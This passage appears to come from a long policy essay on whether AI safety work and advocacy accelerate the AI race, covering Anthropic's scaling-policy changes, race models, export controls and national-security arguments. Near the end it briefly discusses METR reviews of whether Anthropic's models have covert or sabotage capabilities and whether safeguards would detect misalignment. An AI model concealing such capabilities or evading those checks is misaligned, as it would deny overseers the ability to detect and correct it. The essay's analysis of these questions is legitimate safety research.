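These figures are weaker evidence against Anthropic than they look, because the dataset leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where frontier-dependent research is most likely to be. And no paper from 2025 could show what researchers will need once models reach human level, which was Anthropic's main concern. Still, the figures suggest that a company could do most of this research with models slightly behind the best.

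The study measures how much safety research depends on capabilities, but it doesn't measure spillover from safety research to capabilities. A safety paper that used only a small, old model could still contain a training method that every company adopts.

### The critics' case

In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak found its argument unpersuasive, partly because it didn't discuss incentives. He thought a promise not to accelerate needed a much fuller defence, since the founders, employees and investors would all gain from going faster. He also found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

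Some critics think the damage began before Anthropic existed. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible, without releasing them immediately, to increase its lead. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for similar resources, though most executives held back until ChatGPT came out. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, agrees that its researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating capabilities in the past, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

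A new frontier company also attracts money, but some of it would have gone to other AI developers. Suppose investors put $50 billion into Anthropic and would otherwise have put 70% of it into its rivals. The net addition is $15 billion, plus whatever extra the rivals spend to keep up. Nobody outside the companies knows either amount well, but the rivals' extra spending could easily be larger, since a company that fears losing customers may spend a great deal to keep them.

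The money also changes the company that receives it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. A trust with a duty to the company's mission is supposed to protect the company from its shareholders. One reader of Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement.

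### What happened to Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's position on advancing the frontier has clearly changed. Some early investors seem to have understood that it wouldn't advance the frontier at all, and its public statements encouraged that impression. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as ahead of its rivals. Carlsmith thinks a broken promise would count against the company, but he isn't sure there was one. Holding back the first Claude was costly, which suggests to him that Anthropic was genuinely reluctant and later gave way to competition. Whether the reluctance was genuine matters for judging Anthropic's honesty, but much less for predicting what it will do, because a funder who relied on that reluctance was wrong either way.

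Its main safety policy has changed in a similar way. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required a temporary pause in training if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far.

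Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The new version of the company's safety policy relies more on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

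The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the commitment. The argument also counts against Karnofsky's second route, in which a company that competes on responsibility is supposed to lead its rivals to raise their standards. Here the rivals' behaviour was a reason for Anthropic to loosen its own rules.

Later in 2026 Anthropic moved some way back towards restraint. In September Amodei published an essay arguing that the whole industry should slow how fast it improves its models. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, and suspects that a slowdown would mainly protect the companies already at the frontier. In October Amodei defended Anthropic's record, saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese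 government control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) attributes the announcement to Amodei's second essay on the subject. The original policy required more than this, since a company can stop releasing models and continue to train them.

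### The world with and without Anthropic

Overall, Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do things that only a frontier company can do well, such as showing that a model is dangerous or supporting the right regulation, and that the good these do outweighs the harm from its part in the race. But he is wary of counting on such actions when they would seriously hurt the company. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race altogether, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

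He warns that the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's research and example lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. If each week of acceleration adds 0.02 points of risk and there is no race effect, Anthropic could bring AI forward by 25 weeks before it did more harm than good. If the same people would otherwise have worked at nonprofits and lowered the risk by 0.3 points, the company's counterfactual benefit is only 0.2 points, and the threshold falls to 10 weeks. A race effect of 0.1 points would halve that to 5 weeks. If the staff would have stayed at OpenAI, much of the acceleration would have happened anyway, and the comparison looks better for Anthropic.

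The comparison also depends on when we imagine Anthropic disappearing. If it vanished today, its rivals would still have their data centres, their investors and their habit of releasing models quickly, so losing the most careful of the racing companies sounds bad. But if nobody had founded it in 2021, the race itself might be slower. Carlsmith considers the current landscape, so his comparison could credit Anthropic for being careful in the race without counting any speed-up it caused. An evaluator deciding whether to fund the next safety-focused company needs the comparison that starts at the founding.

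Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, even though nobody can observe the other world:

| Evidence | What would favour Anthropic | What would favour its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' adoption of its practices | They copy costly safeguards and keep them | They copy only cheap measures, or copy its retreats |
| Timing of its releases | It holds back models that would take the lead | It releases as soon as it can take the lead |
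| Rivals' reactions to a release | Their schedules and budgets don't change | They bring launches forward or cut testing short |
| Rivals' reactions to a delay | They delay too | They use the time to win its customers |

The record on adoption is mixed. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months after Anthropic's first scaling policy, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Almost a year later, Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment for a related reason.

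Release dates are public but hard to interpret. Companies that buy the same chips at the same time will often finish training at about the same time, so two launches in one week needn't mean either company hurried the other. Internal messages about why a company moved a date would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

The pause of November 2026 is a more useful test because Anthropic announced it in advance and gave safety as the reason. Altman has expressed support for slowing down, and OpenAI has its own pacing proposal, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses alongside Amodei's. If OpenAI and Google also hold back models that are ready for release, that will be the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's second route. If they release on schedule and take Anthropic's customers, Karnofsky will have been right that a careful company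 can't slow the others by stepping back, and the critics will have a stronger case that it can't lead them either.

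## Whether governance advocacy and national-security arguments intensify competition

Governance advocacy can change how hard companies and states compete to build AI models, which is the race effect, r, in the earlier equation. This may be the main side effect of a governance project, because laws and treaties rarely contain ideas that make AI more capable.

A warning that AI could defeat an army also gives generals a reason to want the technology. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the prospect of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to control it and encourages investment. Once officials regard AI as a matter of national security, they can bring in state money and secrecy, and they start to treat foreign researchers as rivals. Export controls slow another country's AI development but may lead it to build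 its own industry. Limiting one way of improving AI shifts researchers to another, and a campaign for regulation can provoke organised opposition.

Harm counts against the advocate only if it would not have happened without the advocacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 5% chance of winning an international limit that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a 10% chance of prompting a government crash programme that raises it by 0.6 points. The expected change in the probability of catastrophe is −0.05 + 0.06 = +0.01 points. If the government would probably have started the programme later anyway, and the campaign therefore causes only half of the harm, the change is −0.05 + 0.03 = −0.02 points.

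### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition makes developers careless. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

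A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. These effects balance at:

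safety level = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. More teams raise the risk because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

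Knowing more usually makes things worse. Suppose everyone can see everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ, which would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore stays behind as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than:

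leader's safety level = Δ / e

A leader who is barely ahead can take almost no precautions without losing the lead. The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
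| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When enmity is low, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

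The results depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, the first team to finish takes everything, and there are no regulators. RLHF is a counterexample to the first assumption because it made models both easier to control and easier to sell, and competition might lead a company to do more safety work of that kind. The results also depend heavily on µ. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose complete safety when µ is at least e × n, but nobody knows how large µ is for real AI development.

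The formula for the leader's safety level is still useful because both sides of the policy dispute can appeal to it. A wider lead makes the leader safer, while more hostility makes it less safe. If an export control doubles the lead, Δ, from 0.2 to 0.4 and also doubles hostility, e, from 0.5 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4.

### The security case

*The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues for a large lead. It compares superintelligence to the technology that the US-led coalition used against Iraq in 1991. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, even against a country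 with nuclear weapons.

He thinks China could catch up, because it can make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories. A larger lead would also help safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on alignment, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He considers a treaty fanciful while the race is close. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that they might never recover from falling a few months behind, so each would be tempted to break the agreement.

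In the model's terms, Aschenbrenner wants a large Δ and treats e as given. But he also predicts an extraordinary Chinese effort once the Communist Party "wakes up" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and his famous essay declaring that America must win might help wake it. He would presumably answer that rising revenues and automated programming will alert the Party anyway. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much sooner the essay might have done so.

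Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat AI as a security problem but reject a race for monopoly. An American project to build superintelligence would need a huge site that satellites could easily see, and they don't expect China to let the project finish without responding. They argue that the major powers already face what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary.

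They are no more hopeful about a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the very abilities that would trigger the pause, and a treaty without verification would be ineffective. They instead propose combining deterrence, controls that keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and more domestic chip manufacturing.

People who treat AI as a national-security issue therefore don't always recommend speed. But this strategy uses espionage and threats to restrain states, which could easily increase the enmity that makes racing dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* also has an author with a commercial interest in rivalry. Two months before it appeared, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale had won a $249 million contract with the Department of Defense in 2022.

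*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence through threats of sabotage is worth studying but unlikely to last. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one data centre, so sabotage would slow progress without stopping it. As AI projects became harder to hack, the threats would also come to depend on missiles, which a government might fire if it wrongly suspected a hidden project.

### The case against racing

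In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that either an AI race or talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also be an existential threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their country's democracy.

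Katzke and Futerman conclude that two well-informed states would each prefer mutual restraint, and would race only for fear that the other was racing. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth. This is why they think imperfect verification could be enough to sustain restraint.

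The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing while the other state doesn't. Someone who expects the winner to control its superintelligence and gain lasting dominance might put that payoff at 12 instead of 2. Racing would then be better whatever the other state did, and verification alone wouldn't change that.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational state could end up racing. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. If it compares only these two risks, it builds. If building also carried a non-overlapping 11% risk of war or of losing its democracy, the total of 21% would favour holding back. People who accept this reasoning could still dispute each of the probabilities.

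They hope verification will work partly because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI and be easy to spot. This is doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by steadily improving the models they already sell. Some data centres would then serve both purposes, and inspectors would learn commercial secrets while checking them.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing also undermines safety research, partly by giving researchers less time with each generation of models. Racing also reduces the value of the research that was supposed to make it safe. Much of that research tests models for dangerous abilities, audits their goals and monitors what they do. The results are most useful if somebody can respond to a bad one with capability restraint, by halting or delaying the next model, and a developer determined to finish first can't do that.

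The argument is slightly overstated if it relies on delay being the only useful response, since a developer can also retrain a model or add a safeguard. But it does show a harm that the earlier accounting omits. If a security campaign intensified the race enough to halve the direct effect of every alignment grant, the example grant's effect would fall from 0.02 points to 0.01, and nobody reviewing that grant would attribute the drop to the campaign.

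The case against racing is weaker when a rival's behaviour is fixed. Taking into account its arguments about risk and the difficulty of gaining a decisive lead, *Against racing to AGI* assigns a state a payoff of 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the other side will race. The paper's conclusion therefore also depends on its claims that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that cooperation or deterrence can make a rival less likely to do so. Recent history offers some evidence about how governments respond.

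### What safety advocates changed in Washington

Talk of a race with China began before most politicians had heard of AI safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. By 2018, Mark Zuckerberg was using Chinese competition to argue against regulation. Defence companies used it to win a larger role for AI in the military, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

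One early use of the national-security argument came from OpenAI, a company founded for safety. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. An official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

People worried about catastrophe had a clearer influence on the October 2022 chip export controls. Several officials who worked on the controls had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, or at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's later thinking about AGI. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

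The United States would probably have imposed some controls without safety advocates. It had already restricted particular Chinese firms, and in 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny had worked for that commission, so its recommendation isn't entirely independent evidence. Safety advocates may have had most influence on the timing of the controls and their focus on AI.

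Others then used the same rivalry with China to argue for different policies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety, would "let China take the lead on AI". The Trump administration kept the language of a race but redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology, which meant selling more chips abroad. Safety advocates didn't create the argument that regulation would help China, which industry had used for years. But some of them probably made it more persuasive by telling officials that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others.

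The premise that China is racing towards AGI may also be wrong. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that it wasn't, because its leaders hadn't made AGI a national target and most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

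If that is right, American rhetoric could help create the race it describes. One anecdote provides a little direct evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The anecdote illustrates how an American document could weaken safety advocates in China without persuading anyone there to build AGI.

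American policy might also be part of the reason China is not racing. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China is concentrating on efficient models, adoption and robotics partly because its companies lack computing power and capital. Supporters of export controls can reasonably claim some credit for this.

### What export controls did to Chinese AI

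China is short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

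Nvidia would probably lead even without controls, so the gap overstates the controls' effect. But controls keep China's chip factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which limits how densely they can pack transistors. A shortage of fast memory also holds back production. David Feith, who supports the controls, reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that their access to computing is limited. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

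Controls may also have strengthened China's determination to do without American chips, though its five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a priority well before 2022. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese suppliers will have half of their domestic AI chip market in 2026. Lifting a restriction evidently doesn't undo its effects. When the United States approved H200 sales, Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. According to the newsletter AI Central, Nvidia had earned nothing from selling H200s to China by April.

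*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This shows that they tried harder, but a company can file many patents and still be unable to make enough chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls can slow and disrupt Chinese efforts but not stop them.

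US export controls seem to have changed the direction of Chinese AI as well as its speed. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied public software projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

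These are correlations from years when interest in language models was growing everywhere, and Jin and colleagues don't claim to have proved a cause. China had also promoted open-source software before the controls. Still, one would expect this pattern if scarce chips made efficient and freely available models more attractive. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

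That matters for safety because developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and anyone can use a published method for saving computing power. A control that delays Chinese companies could therefore speed up companies elsewhere and help terrorists, even though keeping powerful AI away from terrorists is a particular aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Nobody seems to have estimated whether these effects outweigh the delay.

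The reaction has since reached the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and build up American open models. Each step is an understandable response to the one before, but a policy meant to restrict access to powerful AI may end with two governments promoting models that anyone can download. Commercial pressure would have produced some American open models anyway, since Meta was releasing them in 2023.

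The United States has also restricted exports of models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter guardrails. An ally that relied on these models learned that Washington could cut it off, which is a good reason to want a national model. Building one could add another competitor, and in the race model more teams usually mean more risk.

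### Limits that send effort elsewhere

A limit on AI itself can also redirect research. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

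Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could train a model to predict text as well as the rules allowed, then use reinforcement learning to make it much better at programming or research without improving its perplexity.

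Kaplan works for a competitor of the company that made the proposal, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic also published its own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Companies were already doing more reinforcement learning, so the limit would cause only the additional shift. The limit could still slow progress overall if the substitute were less effective. An evaluator would need to compare a world with the limit to one without it, and count any extra danger from the methods that companies switched to.

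### Commitments and campaigns in 2026

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). This is a clear case of a government advertising how powerful AI may be. Yet the accord also led six companies to agree to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

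Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic came earlier in the same month. The timing doesn't show whether the accord was officials' response to public warnings or to the companies' own wishes. It also doesn't show whether the new name will make anyone compete harder.

Other initiatives asked for restraint without appealing to rivalry, including the July letter from employees of frontier companies about slowing automated AI development. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework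 for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

These initiatives show that warnings about powerful AI can lead people to propose cooperation, contrary to the simplest version of the worry about advertising. So far they have produced little that would bind a government or company determined to race, and Karnofsky thinks many developers are determined to race. The initiatives' direct effect and the harm they do may both be small. A declaration calling for testing and shared warnings gives a rival less reason for alarm than a plan to achieve military dominance.

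Richard Ngo worried about a different side effect: campaigning for a pause could turn the safety movement from a community driven by curiosity about technical problems into one driven by pessimism and moral display. He was working at OpenAI when he wrote this, which he disclosed after a reader asked him to. He compared the change to environmentalists opposing nuclear power or carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". He had seen people object to useful alignment research on similar grounds.

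One critic replied that the story is just as plausible with the roles reversed. Technical research might make steady progress but still arrive too late, and might speed up the race by drawing talented people into capabilities work. Advocates might build broad coalitions, as environmentalists did, and win legislation, international cooperation and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at directing money to renewable energy. He thought alignment research would be harder to speed up in that way, because money is less of a bottleneck and progress is harder to measure.

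Both described a real risk, but neither had evidence of how common it is. Ngo also said that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to show that their work had no capabilities spillover, just as renewable energy researchers couldn't work if they had to prove that they emitted no carbon. Campaigners seem to deserve the same allowance, since they can't prove that no official will ever take a warning as a reason to hurry. But they have some control over which arguments they use. Telling a government that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others makes racing alone look more rewarding, while telling it that nobody yet knows how to control such a system makes it look less so.

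## Whether faster progress and cheaper safety raise the risk

Whether the example grant does more good than harm depends heavily on h, the risk that each week of acceleration adds, which so far could be anything from −0.002 to +0.02 percentage points. Few people have published an estimate of it, but it is easier to judge in parts:

h = P × g / 52 − b

Here P is the probability that powerful AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives on its present schedule, and g is the fraction of that risk that an extra year would remove by giving researchers and regulators more time. The last term, b, is the weekly risk of other catastrophes that powerful AI would end. If P is 10% and an extra year removes a tenth of it, the first part is 10 × 0.1 / 52 ≈ 0.019 percentage points a week, close to the top of the range. If an extra year removes only a fiftieth, it is about 0.004.

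The other catastrophes probably matter less. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century, or roughly 0.0006 percentage points a week. Suppose powerful AI would end that danger, and an extra year before it arrives would remove a tenth of the risk from AI. Hurrying then lowers the total risk only if P is below a third of 1%.

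People disagree enormously about P, but this matters less than it seems to. If a grant removes a fraction f of the risk, its direct effect is f × P, so when b is negligible:

break-even acceleration in weeks = d / h = 52 × f / g

The break-even time doesn't depend on P. If g is a tenth, a grant that removes 1/500 of the risk breaks even at about one week, whether P is 2% or 50%. A funder who is unsure how dangerous AI is can still compare the grant with the value of extra time, but needs an estimate of g.

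### Reasons to think delay helps little

Some people think g is small or even negative because chips accumulate during a delay. If developers stopped training larger models for a year while the available computing power grew fourfold, the first model after the pause could use four times the computing power of the last one before it. Society would then face a year's worth of new abilities at once, with less chance to learn from the failures of intermediate models.

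This is a reasonable worry about a pause that stops training but leaves the chip factories running. It is weaker if companies buy fewer chips when they can't use them, and it hardly applies to most spillovers. A popular product attracts money for more chips, as ChatGPT did, so that kind of acceleration adds computing power as well as using it.

Another argument is that a careful developer needs to stay at the frontier. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei wrote that a responsible company's efforts to raise industry standards are "hugely more effective" if it is there. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can make a reasonable developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety. If extra usefulness has diminishing returns, a developer with a very useful model loses less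 by giving some of it up.

Both arguments are strongest when only the careful developer receives the gain. A published alignment method is available to every developer, so it may make powerful AI arrive sooner without widening anyone's lead.

A wider lead can also make the pursuers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A simple game is weak evidence about how a company's board would behave, but it suggests that a funder who counts the leader's extra caution should also count its rivals' reactions.

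### What METR's reviews imply

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's overall argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

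The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had also cited limited capabilities.

Limited capabilities protect people only until the models improve. Acceleration shortens that period, so other protections have to be ready sooner. If safeguards improve mainly because researchers have had more time, every week lost to acceleration does some harm. But if the main reason is that researchers can study stronger models, acceleration brings the safeguards forward too, and g is closer to zero. The earlier analysis of 477 safety works favours the first possibility, because under 3% of them needed a frontier model, though it left out the companies'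 unpublished research. In either case, a good safety record with weak models is poor evidence that reaching strong ones sooner would be harmless.

That date may be getting closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

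In the earlier example, a safety method worth half a point on a capability index brought powerful AI forward by two weeks. If the best models improved twice as fast, the same method would bring it forward by only one week. But if AI also doubled the speed of safety research, each lost week would mean twice as much lost safety work, so the total harm would stay the same. If safety research is harder to automate than capabilities research, this spillover does less harm, but the overall danger grows because powerful AI arrives with less safety work done.

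### Problems that leaders can see

Safety work can also bring deployment forward without making a model more capable. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes problems that company leaders and governments can see from problems that are obscure to them or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful system while a visible problem looks unsolved, but they may well deploy one with hidden problems. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

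Suppose the visible problems would take six years to solve and the hidden ones eight. Companies deploy after six years, and for two years they use systems with unsolved hidden problems. If extra funding cuts the time needed to solve the visible problems to five years, that period grows to three years. If somebody instead convinces leaders that the hidden problems are real, they wait eight years to deploy and the period disappears.

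This is why Wei Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. It may even be a better use of a researcher's time, because companies may never adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. Wei Dai thought of the argument after being unexpectedly dismayed to hear that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

The weakest premise is that leaders will wait to deploy a system until its visible problems are solved. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused the MechaHitler scandal. If leaders would deploy anyway, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without hastening its deployment.

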